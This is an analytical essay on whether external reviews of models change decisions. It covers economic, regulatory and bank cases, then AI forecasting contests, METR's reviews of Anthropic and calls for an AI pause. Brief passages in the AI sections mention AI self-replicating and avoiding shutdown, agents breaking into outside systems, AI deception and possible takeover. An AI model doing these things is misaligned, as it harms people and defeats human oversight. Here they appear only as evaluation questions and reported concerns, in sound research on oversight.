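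Bernanke's recommendation to replace fan charts with scenarios could make later reviews harder. David Aikman, an economist at King's College London, pointed out that fan charts can be tested against outcomes, but it isn't obvious how to test scenarios, which have no probabilities attached.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. The calculation has four steps:

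1. Project population, economic output and emissions far into the future.
2. Estimate how an extra tonne would change the climate.
3. Put a money value on the resulting damage.
4. Discount future damage to find its value today.

The last step has a large effect because most of the damage is decades away. At a discount rate *r*, damage of D dollars in *t* years is worth

D ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

today. With a rate of 3%, damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as $52. With 2%, it counts as $138.

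The group of federal agencies that had set the official values asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review its method. According to the Institute for Policy Integrity, the Academies largely endorsed the approach but recommended updating it. They wanted the government to treat each of the four steps as a separate module, so that specialists could check and replace one without changing the others.

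The National Academies' final report came out on 11 January 2017, nine days before Donald Trump became president. In March, Trump disbanded the group of agencies, and his administration then counted mainly damage within the United States and used higher discount rates. These changes lowered the estimated social cost of carbon to between $1 and $7 a tonne. In 2020, a federal court rejected the use of the domestic figure in one regulation, but the government still did not adopt the Academies' recommendations.

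Joe Biden restored the group in 2021, and it adopted an interim figure of $51. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then produced its own estimates in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). The central value is $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, with a discount rate of 2%. The value is $120 at a rate of 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. Mondaq, a legal news site, attributes most of the rise from $51 to the lower discount rate and better science.

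EPA also had the new method reviewed by a panel of outside experts, which held a public meeting in March 2023. EPA changed the report in response and published its replies. One of the reviewers, the economist Maureen Cropper, wrote in comments published by EPA (2023) that the agency had adopted all of the Academies' short-term recommendations and some of the longer-term ones. Cropper had co-chaired the Academies' committee, so she was well placed to know whether EPA had followed its recommendations but was not a fully independent judge of whether they were right.

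The Academies' review therefore clearly changed a model, and the new model produced a figure almost four times as high. The evidence that it changed decisions is weaker. A higher value could change a decision. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and prevents a million tonnes of emissions would fail a cost-benefit test at $51 a tonne but pass at $190. EPA used the new values to estimate the climate benefits of a regulation on pollution from oil and gas production, in an analysis published with the regulation. This doesn't show that EPA would have written a weaker regulation without the new values.

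Bledsoe, Homrighausen and Detrich reported at the time that lawyers expected other agencies to adopt the new values. Those agencies had little more than a year to do so, because on 20 January 2025 Trump returned to office, disbanded the group again and withdrew its estimates. In May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law clearly required it.

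Trump's order called the calculation illogical, poorly supported and political, and objected that no legislation provided for it. The first three complaints are about the quality of the model, but they weren't based on a new review by the Academies. The lack of legislation helps explain why two presidents could drop the estimates so easily. Agencies used the estimates because the president wanted them to, so the Academies' review could improve them but couldn't stop a later president from dropping them.

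### Britain's rules for government models

In October 2012 the UK's Department for Transport cancelled its award of a contract to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. Staff had made mistakes in calculating how much financial security bidders should provide, partly by mixing up figures that included inflation with figures that did not. Virgin, a losing bidder, had challenged the award in court. The government had to repay the bidders' costs of about £40 million.

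The heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, to find out how departments checked their models. In HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance*, Macpherson counted more than 500 "business-critical" models, meaning those on which important decisions depended. Good practice existed in some departments but not across the government. The eight recommendations, published in March 2013, included these rules:

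- Each critical model should have one named senior official responsible for it throughout its life.
- Advice to ministers that relies on a model should summarise how staff checked it, and the responsible official should confirm that its limits are understood.
- The head of each department should confirm in its annual report that it has a suitable system for checking critical models.
- Departments should keep a list of those models, preferably a public one.

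Under these rules, the check happens just before a decision. An official who advises a minister to sign a contract has to explain how staff tested the numbers, and a named person can be blamed if the explanation is false. In 2015 the government then published the Aqua Book, a guide to producing and checking analysis.

Later reports have looked at whether departments comply. HM Treasury reported on progress in 2015, with help from a working group of government analysts. In *The MOD Response to the Macpherson Review*, the Defence Scientific Advisory Council (DSAC), a body of outside advisers, examined the Ministry of Defence, including its culture, staff training and records of how it had checked each model. Paterson (2018) looked back after five years in *The Macpherson Review*, written for the Government Actuary's Department.

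The most independent check came from the National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor. Its report *Financial modelling in government* (2022) credited the Treasury with improving the quality of models after 2013, but still found weaknesses in how departments checked their models and dealt with uncertainty. It also described how NHS Test and Trace, which ran coronavirus testing in England, underestimated demand for September 2020. People waited longer for results, and some couldn't get tests.

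That failure doesn't prove that the rules were useless, because demand for tests was hard to predict in a new epidemic and even a properly checked model can be wrong. But the audits mainly show whether departments follow a procedure, which is a step before any of the four effects. Comparing how often modelling errors forced departments to reverse decisions before and after 2013 would measure more, though it would require finding the errors that departments never announced.

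### How JPMorgan approved a faulty model

The American bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. A separate group that reviewed the bank's models had approved a new one just as the trades were becoming dangerous.

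The new model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At JPMorgan, a VaR of $100 million meant that losses should exceed $100 million on only about 5% of trading days. The bank set limits on VaR, and a trading desk that went over its limit was supposed to cut its risk or get permission to continue.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) and the bank's own inquiry describe roughly this sequence:

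1. During 2011 a specialist in the Chief Investment Office's London team developed the new model. He had never built a VaR model before.
2. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit, and its trades pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Managers pressed the review group to finish its work on the new model.
3. The group knew that staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and that the office had tested it on only a short period of past data. It approved the model anyway at the end of January, on condition that the office made improvements such as automating the spreadsheets.
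4. The office's reported VaR fell at once from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach.
5. The office didn't complete the improvements, and the review group didn't check. By late March the portfolio had grown to about $157 billion, three times its size at the start of the year.
6. In May the bank went back to the old model. The office's average VaR for the first quarter rose from the $67 million it had reported to $129 million.

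The best-known mistake was in a spreadsheet formula. To measure how much a rate had changed, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates:

(new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct answer was 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 4.8%. Every movement looked half as large as it was, which made the portfolio seem less risky. The bank's investigators could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet. It may have been after the approval, in which case even a careful review in January would have missed it. Automating the spreadsheets, as the group had asked, might have prevented the error.

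JPMorgan's task force blamed operational errors in the new model for hiding the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. This explanation makes the failure sound more technical than it was. The reviewers formally met most of the tests of effective challenge in the Federal Reserve's guidance, issued nine months earlier. They worked outside the trading office, understood models and could refuse approval. But refusal would have left the whole bank in breach of its limit, so the model's supporters had a strong and urgent reason to press for approval. Approving it with conditions let the reviewers record their objections without delaying anyone, though once the trading office had its lower risk estimate, it had little reason to meet the conditions.

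Staff were also wary of discussing the purpose of model changes. Carrier Management (2013) reports that an engineer emailed colleagues about rearranging the bank's risk modelling to cope with the office's growing risk figures. A member of the central risk modelling group then phoned to warn of "a bit of sensitivity around this topic". The email concerned capital rules, not the VaR model, but the warning suggests that a central control group was helping to avoid an awkward record.

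The new model changed the reported risk and made it easier for traders to keep and enlarge their positions. But a better review might not have prevented the losses, because managers could have ignored an accurate VaR figure. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers usually raised the limit or ignored the breach.

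### Fiscal councils and official optimism

Single cases can't show how often review works, so economists have compared many countries. Official budget forecasts tend to be too optimistic, by an average of 0.28% of GDP one year ahead and 0.93% two years ahead in a group of 24 countries. Budget rules can make this worse, because a government that would otherwise break a borrowing limit can forecast faster growth instead of cutting spending.

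Many countries have set up fiscal councils, independent bodies that check the government's forecasts or make their own. To test whether councils help, researchers compare the bias and accuracy of official forecasts in countries with and without them, allowing for other differences such as the state of the economy.

One such study used the International Monetary Fund's 2016 data on fiscal councils to examine forecasts of economic growth and the budget balance. It linked councils to more accurate and less optimistic forecasts and to better compliance with budget rules, according to an abstract quoted in Club Troppo's *Independent fiscal councils (probably) improve forecasting and adherence to fiscal rules SHOCK!* (2018). The study called the evidence tentative.

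Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (2022) compared actual budgets with government projections in all 27 EU countries from 1998 to 2020 (summarised on VoxEU). Budgets tended to turn out better than projected where a council with a lot of media attention produced or assessed the economic forecast. This is some of the only statistical evidence that review improves results, but governments may have either borrowed less because a council was watching or published more pessimistic projections that were easier to beat.

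Independence alone may not remove the bias. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) examined forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and found that those by international bodies had some of the same problems as those by governments. The paper attributes this to governments knowing things about their budgets that outsiders don't. Outside forecasters who move their figures towards the government's to capture that knowledge also pick up its optimism. A council that depends on the finance ministry for its data could easily do the same.

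### Models that bank supervisors approved

Since 2007, large European banks have been able to use their own models, with their supervisor's approval, to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank that predicts fewer defaults needs less capital, so it gains from a model that is too optimistic.

*The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested whether German banks had taken advantage of this. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a time the same bank used its own models for some loans and the old fixed rules for others. Many companies also borrowed from several banks. The study could therefore compare similar loans, made in the same economy, that differed mainly in how the bank calculated its capital.

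In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If 2% of a bank's loans defaulted, for example, its model would have predicted only 1% to 1.5%. Loans under the models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed rules, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk that the models understated. The final version adds that banks with more to gain underreported risk more.

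The pattern is hard to explain as honest error, because honest mistakes wouldn't grow with the reward for making them. It also shows that a model can be unsound even after a powerful outsider approves it. A supervisor examines a model for a few weeks or months, while the bank's experts work on it for years and can find choices that lower the result without breaking a rule.

A tougher second review of banks' models changed their results. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, carried out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings and gave banks binding deadlines to correct them. The investigations raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which their capital requirements are based, by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models involved. For a bank with €12 of capital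 for every €100 of those assets, a 12% increase would lower the capital ratio from 12% to 10.7%.

The review thus changed the models and their results. It probably also changed decisions, since a bank whose capital ratio falls has to raise capital, lend less or accept a thinner margin above its minimum. It is not known whether fewer banks will fail as a result. The figures are also evidence that earlier approval was too lenient, because supervisors had accepted most of these models before the ECB re-examined them.

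### Who accepts review in the first place

Such comparisons can mislead if the countries or firms that accept review already differed from those that don't. Suppose careful governments overestimate their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP and careless ones by 1%. If only the careful ones set up fiscal councils, councils will appear in a simple comparison to reduce the bias by 0.8% of GDP, even if they have no effect.

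Comparing changes over time helps isolate a council's effect. If forecast bias falls from 1% to 0.4% in countries that create a council and from 1% to 0.7% in the others, the council's apparent effect is 0.3 percentage points, not 0.6. This assumes that bias would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. But a government that creates a council may have just replaced a dishonest one, in which case its forecasts would have improved anyway.

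EU law provides a better test because, since 2013, it has required euro-area governments to base their budgets on forecasts that an independent body produces or endorses. This weakens the argument that only careful countries have councils. But the rule took effect as Europe was recovering from its debt crisis, and forecasts often look less optimistic when the economy does better than expected. Countries could also still decide how much money and publicity to give their councils, and Beetsma and colleagues found the benefit among councils with high media impact.

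The German study reduces this problem by comparing loans within the same bank. The Bank of England chose to invite Bernanke and had already begun to replace its data systems, so some of the changes after the review would have happened without it, and nobody knows how many.

Case studies are also biased by which cases become public. Journalists and parliaments investigate disasters, so the public knows about JPMorgan's VaR model but not about faulty models that reviewers at other banks privately rejected. The public record probably makes private review look worse than it is, and it may make reviews that organisations publish themselves look better than they are.

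A government department with 40 similar models and enough staff to review 20 closely could choose the 20 at random, then compare the errors and decisions in both groups a few years later. This would give clearer evidence of whether review changes decisions. The other 20 would still get the ordinary checks, so the department would not have to leave an important model unexamined.

### When review has had an effect

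Some conditions recur in the cases where review made a difference, but the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Condition | Main evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody must act on the findings | The ECB's binding deadlines; Florida's control over which hurricane models insurers may use | Well supported for changes to models and their results, less so for better outcomes |
| The findings get public attention | Fiscal councils in the EU | One large statistical study, with doubts about cause |
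| The modeller has to respond | The Bank of England's response to Bernanke; EPA's replies to its reviewers | Several cases, but no comparison with reviews that allowed silence |
| The review comes early enough to use | The Academies' report, nine days before a change of president; JPMorgan's rushed approval | Two failures |
| Someone checks that the corrections happen | JPMorgan's unfinished improvements | One failure, though the ECB's deadlines point the same way |
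| Reviewers have their own information | Merola and Pérez's study of budget forecasts | One statistical study |

Publicity can partly substitute for the authority to order changes, and vice versa. The ECB examined banks' models in private and didn't need publicity, because it could order a bank to change them. A fiscal council usually can't give a finance minister orders, so it depends on embarrassing a government that ignores it. The outside panels on US Social Security also lack that power, and have had a clearer effect on presentation than on assumptions.

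Chile binds its government to outside review more tightly than most countries do. Panels of outside experts estimate the long-run price of copper, the country's main export, and the economy's underlying growth. The finance ministry uses these estimates to calculate how much it may spend under its budget rule, so a minister who expects copper to boom can't easily spend money on that basis. In the years after Chile adopted the system, its official forecasts were notably free of the optimism common in government forecasts. But Chile is only one country, and its commitment to saving its copper income is unusually strong.

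Requiring decision-makers to follow a number gives people more reason to influence it. German banks had to use their models' estimates to set their capital, so they gained from making the estimates too low. Copper producers have no similar control over Chile's panels. When the people who build a model also benefit from its results, reviewers need the power to recheck it after approval, as the ECB did and JPMorgan's review group did not.

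## What reviews of AI forecasts have changed

Reviews by Peter Johnson and titotal moved the median date in the *AI 2027* timelines model by more than two years. Eli Lifland's own forecast moved much less, and nobody rewrote the scenario. It is harder to find a review that changed what AI funders, developers or regulators did.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of its probabilities about AI past a stated threshold. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, wrote that better answers could change how the Fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

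| Claim | The Fund's probability | Prize if it fell to | Prize if it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |

AGI here roughly meant AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The prize for the first and third claims rose to $1.5 million if the probability went below 3% or above 75%. The Fund wanted large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its grants.

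The thresholds were within the range of published opinion. Carlsmith's original six probabilities imply a risk of about 8% once powerful AI is possible, which is close to the 7% threshold. Good Judgment's superforecasters later put the overall risk at 1% and the chance of such AI at 80%, which implies a risk of a little over 1% once such AI is possible. The definitions differ somewhat, but an author who had persuaded the Fund to adopt the superforecasters' view would have earned $1.5 million.

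The Fund itself would judge whether its views had changed, and would not explain individual decisions. Beckstead recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. A panel of superforecasters would therefore check some entries, and could recommend a prize of at least $200,000 for someone the Fund had wrongly denied one of the largest prizes.

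FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline. The Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying the Fund would probably never pay the prizes. The contest therefore provides no evidence on whether large rewards can change a funder's mind.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. It received 135 entries and gave six of them a total of $225,000, as Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Most of the winners argued that powerful AI was further away or less dangerous than many people in the field believed.

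Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 prizes for arguing that long-term interest rates would be higher than they were if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, because investors would then see less point in saving. Quintin Pope won the other for disputing an argument, based on human evolution, that AI's abilities could suddenly outgrow its good behaviour. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI was less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default.

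Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts debated the risk of human extinction. It called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the Institute in December 2022, before the contest began, so the contest can't have led to those grants.

Schukraft did not name any probability or grant that had changed. The judges rewarded some entries for clearly stating conclusions that the judges rejected. That is a good way to encourage criticism, but it means that a prize is not evidence that the judges changed their minds.

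### An experiment in persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute tested persuasion more directly in 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Of the 22 participants, those worried about AI were all experts in the field, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Over about two months, they read and discussed each other's arguments and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

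After the discussion, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Each crux had to have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each answer was and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was, so the researchers could calculate how much the answer should narrow the gap on average. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20.

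The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly serious harm might come. The researchers found little sign that either side had misunderstood the other. They thought the disagreement was better explained by differences in long-term expectations and in general outlook, such as how much evidence someone needs before expecting a break with history.

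The experiment was small, and the Institute chose people because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how an undecided official would react to a review. But it suggests that the Future Fund set a hard test, because the worried group lowered its estimate by a fifth, while the Fund would have had to cut its own by more than half.

### What Anthropic did after METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented series of reviews in AI, and METR's *Updates* page gives most of their publication dates. Several changes at Anthropic followed the first review of its argument about automated research, but the order of events limits which of them that review could have caused.

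| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | METR starts reviewing the February report's section on automated research |
| 25 March | METR sends Anthropic a list of disagreements |
| 8 May | METR publishes the review |
| August | Anthropic publishes its next risk report, with a new threshold for automated research |
| 12 August | METR starts its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic |
| September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower AI development and promises to embed outside evaluators |
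| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR |
| 5 November | METR publishes the acceleration assessment and a review of the August report's section on automated research |

The revised text is the change easiest to trace to METR. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five did not initially choose "unlikely", the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five again and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of its review on that basis.

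The correction hardly affected the argument. The lowest answer covered any probability under 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%". Anthropic had questioned only the employees who gave alarming answers, and METR worried that this might have encouraged them to give reassuring ones, though it had no evidence of strong pressure.

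The new threshold is a more important change. METR had criticised the February report for considering only full automation, since AI might run all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated research, which depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. That is close to what METR had asked Anthropic to consider.

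METR's criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic had its own reasons to look at acceleration. Its 2025 policy already had a separate threshold for AI that dramatically sped up progress, and the company was monitoring its research for signs of acceleration before METR finished the review. Its February tests were becoming too easy for its models. An outsider would need drafts of the policy or an account from the people who wrote it to establish METR's influence.

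Other changes to the policy show that a rewritten threshold isn't necessarily stricter. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, a harder threshold to reach. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give attackers significant help but judged that the models did not meet the new threshold.

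### Wider access for evaluators

Evaluators' access to Anthropic improved during the year. In the spring, Anthropic could veto METR's review, though it removed nothing. METR said at the time that it wanted to limit the company to redactions. For a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to test the model, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

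Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that by mid-October, six METR evaluators had access at Anthropic comparable to an employee's and could publish without a company veto. The new terms did not apply to work already under way. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic still had a veto. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

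METR got the change it had wanted, but others had asked for it too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the new access to Amodei's promise and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In the same period, AI agents had broken into outside systems, and METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about such incidents. Any of these could have mattered as much as METR's reviews. METR's November findings can't explain the new access, because Anthropic announced the access three weeks before METR published them.

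Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the companies they review and not to depend on them financially. Financial independence will be hard to achieve if AI companies pay for most of the evaluation.

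These changes to the review process may lead to better reviews, but they don't show that Anthropic has trained, released or held back a model because of METR's findings. If Anthropic declared that it had crossed its research threshold and then acted differently as a result, that would be a clear sign of influence.

### Forecasts behind actual decisions

The Future Fund is the clearest case of a funder using these models to decide where to spend money. Beckstead based the 15% probability of catastrophe partly on Carlsmith's report, whose component probabilities he found reasonable, though he thought the total might be too low. He estimated when AGI would arrive by intuitively combining several models, including Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors and a 2021 model by Tom Davidson that gave an 8% chance by 2036.

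By then, Beckstead had read some of the reviews of Carlsmith's report. He found them helpful to varying degrees but thought none would have won a large prize. Reviewers had therefore informed the Fund without changing its position much. Beckstead also acknowledged that the Fund's probabilities were betting odds it considered fair, not the output of a well-tested model.

There is less evidence from governments. US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, but he didn't cite it as the reason for any policy. Lifland made the first corrections to the scenario's timelines model that month, and titotal's critique came out in June. If the scenario influenced Vance, it did so before most of the outside checking.

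AI companies tie some decisions to estimates of research automation, but the decisions can be minor. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that if it became less confident that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. METR agreed. Under that rule, a review that overturned Anthropic's conclusion would first have led to more comprehensive risk reports.

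### The call for a pause

Five days after METR published its November assessment, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier and named the assessment as the biggest single reason. They calculated that the speedup in progress from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz lists others who revised their views in response, including the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

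METR had provided a new measurement of a quantity the forecasters' model predicts, rather than checking the model itself as the *AI 2027* reviews did. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. But companies have reasons to exaggerate, and an outsider who has seen the records can make the same claim more believable.

Lifland and colleagues then called for developers to pause or substantially slow down, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their argument relied partly on the forecast date, but they also believed that companies were not on course to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the instructions for training one. A reviewer would have to examine those claims separately, because someone could accept the 2027 date and still reject the pause.

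Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, made a similar call in November. He thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better.

It is unclear whether any government has answered either call. Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the White House accord both came earlier, so neither can be a response. The essay may instead have influenced Lifland and colleagues, who put the word "pace" in quotation marks when they called for slower development.

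### Why the effects have been small

Reviews often arrive too late. METR published its first review of the automated-research argument nine weeks after starting work. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. The November review covered models from nearly four months earlier. METR's acceleration assessment, by contrast, described conditions in October, and forecasters reacted within days. Its timeliness may explain the quick reaction, but its findings were also much more surprising.

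Readers may also already discount the models. Suppose an official gives the *AI 2027* timelines model a weight of 30% and other evidence the remaining 70%. If a review moves the model's date by 27 months, the official's date moves by about eight months. Beckstead and Lifland both treated models as one input among several, so a small change in their views doesn't mean they ignored the reviewers. This explanation applies less to readers who remember only a headline date.

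A company's incentives could outweigh any review. In October, the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin listed choices by Anthropic that seemed at odds with its warnings, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed.

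Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and predated the call to slow down, and that the policy needed flexibility. He pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos, supporting a California safety law and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. These sacrifices are real, so evidence of danger does sometimes affect the company. But Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. On that view, a review that found faster acceleration could justify asking everyone to slow down, but it would be a weak reason for Anthropic to do so alone.

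Some disputes may be too deep for a model review to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment is the best evidence for this, because its participants had time, understood each other and still barely changed their views. That evidence applies mainly to disputes about the probability of catastrophe. Disagreements about timelines seem easier to shift, since one measurement changed several prominent forecasts in November, though Mowshowitz and others remained less convinced that 2027 was likely.

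In some cases there was little to change. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May but agreed that the risk was very low, which gave the company reason to change its argument but not to withdraw Opus 4.6.

A funder could find out which explanation fits its own case by writing down, before commissioning a review, its current estimate, how much it relies on the model, and which grants it would make or cancel at different results. If the review then changed the model's forecast but not the funder's estimate, the funder was discounting the model. If the estimate crossed a threshold at which the funder had said it would change its grants, and the grants stayed the same, something other than the forecast was determining them. The Future Fund published its estimates and the changes in them that would matter to it, but never said which grants it would make or cancel in response.
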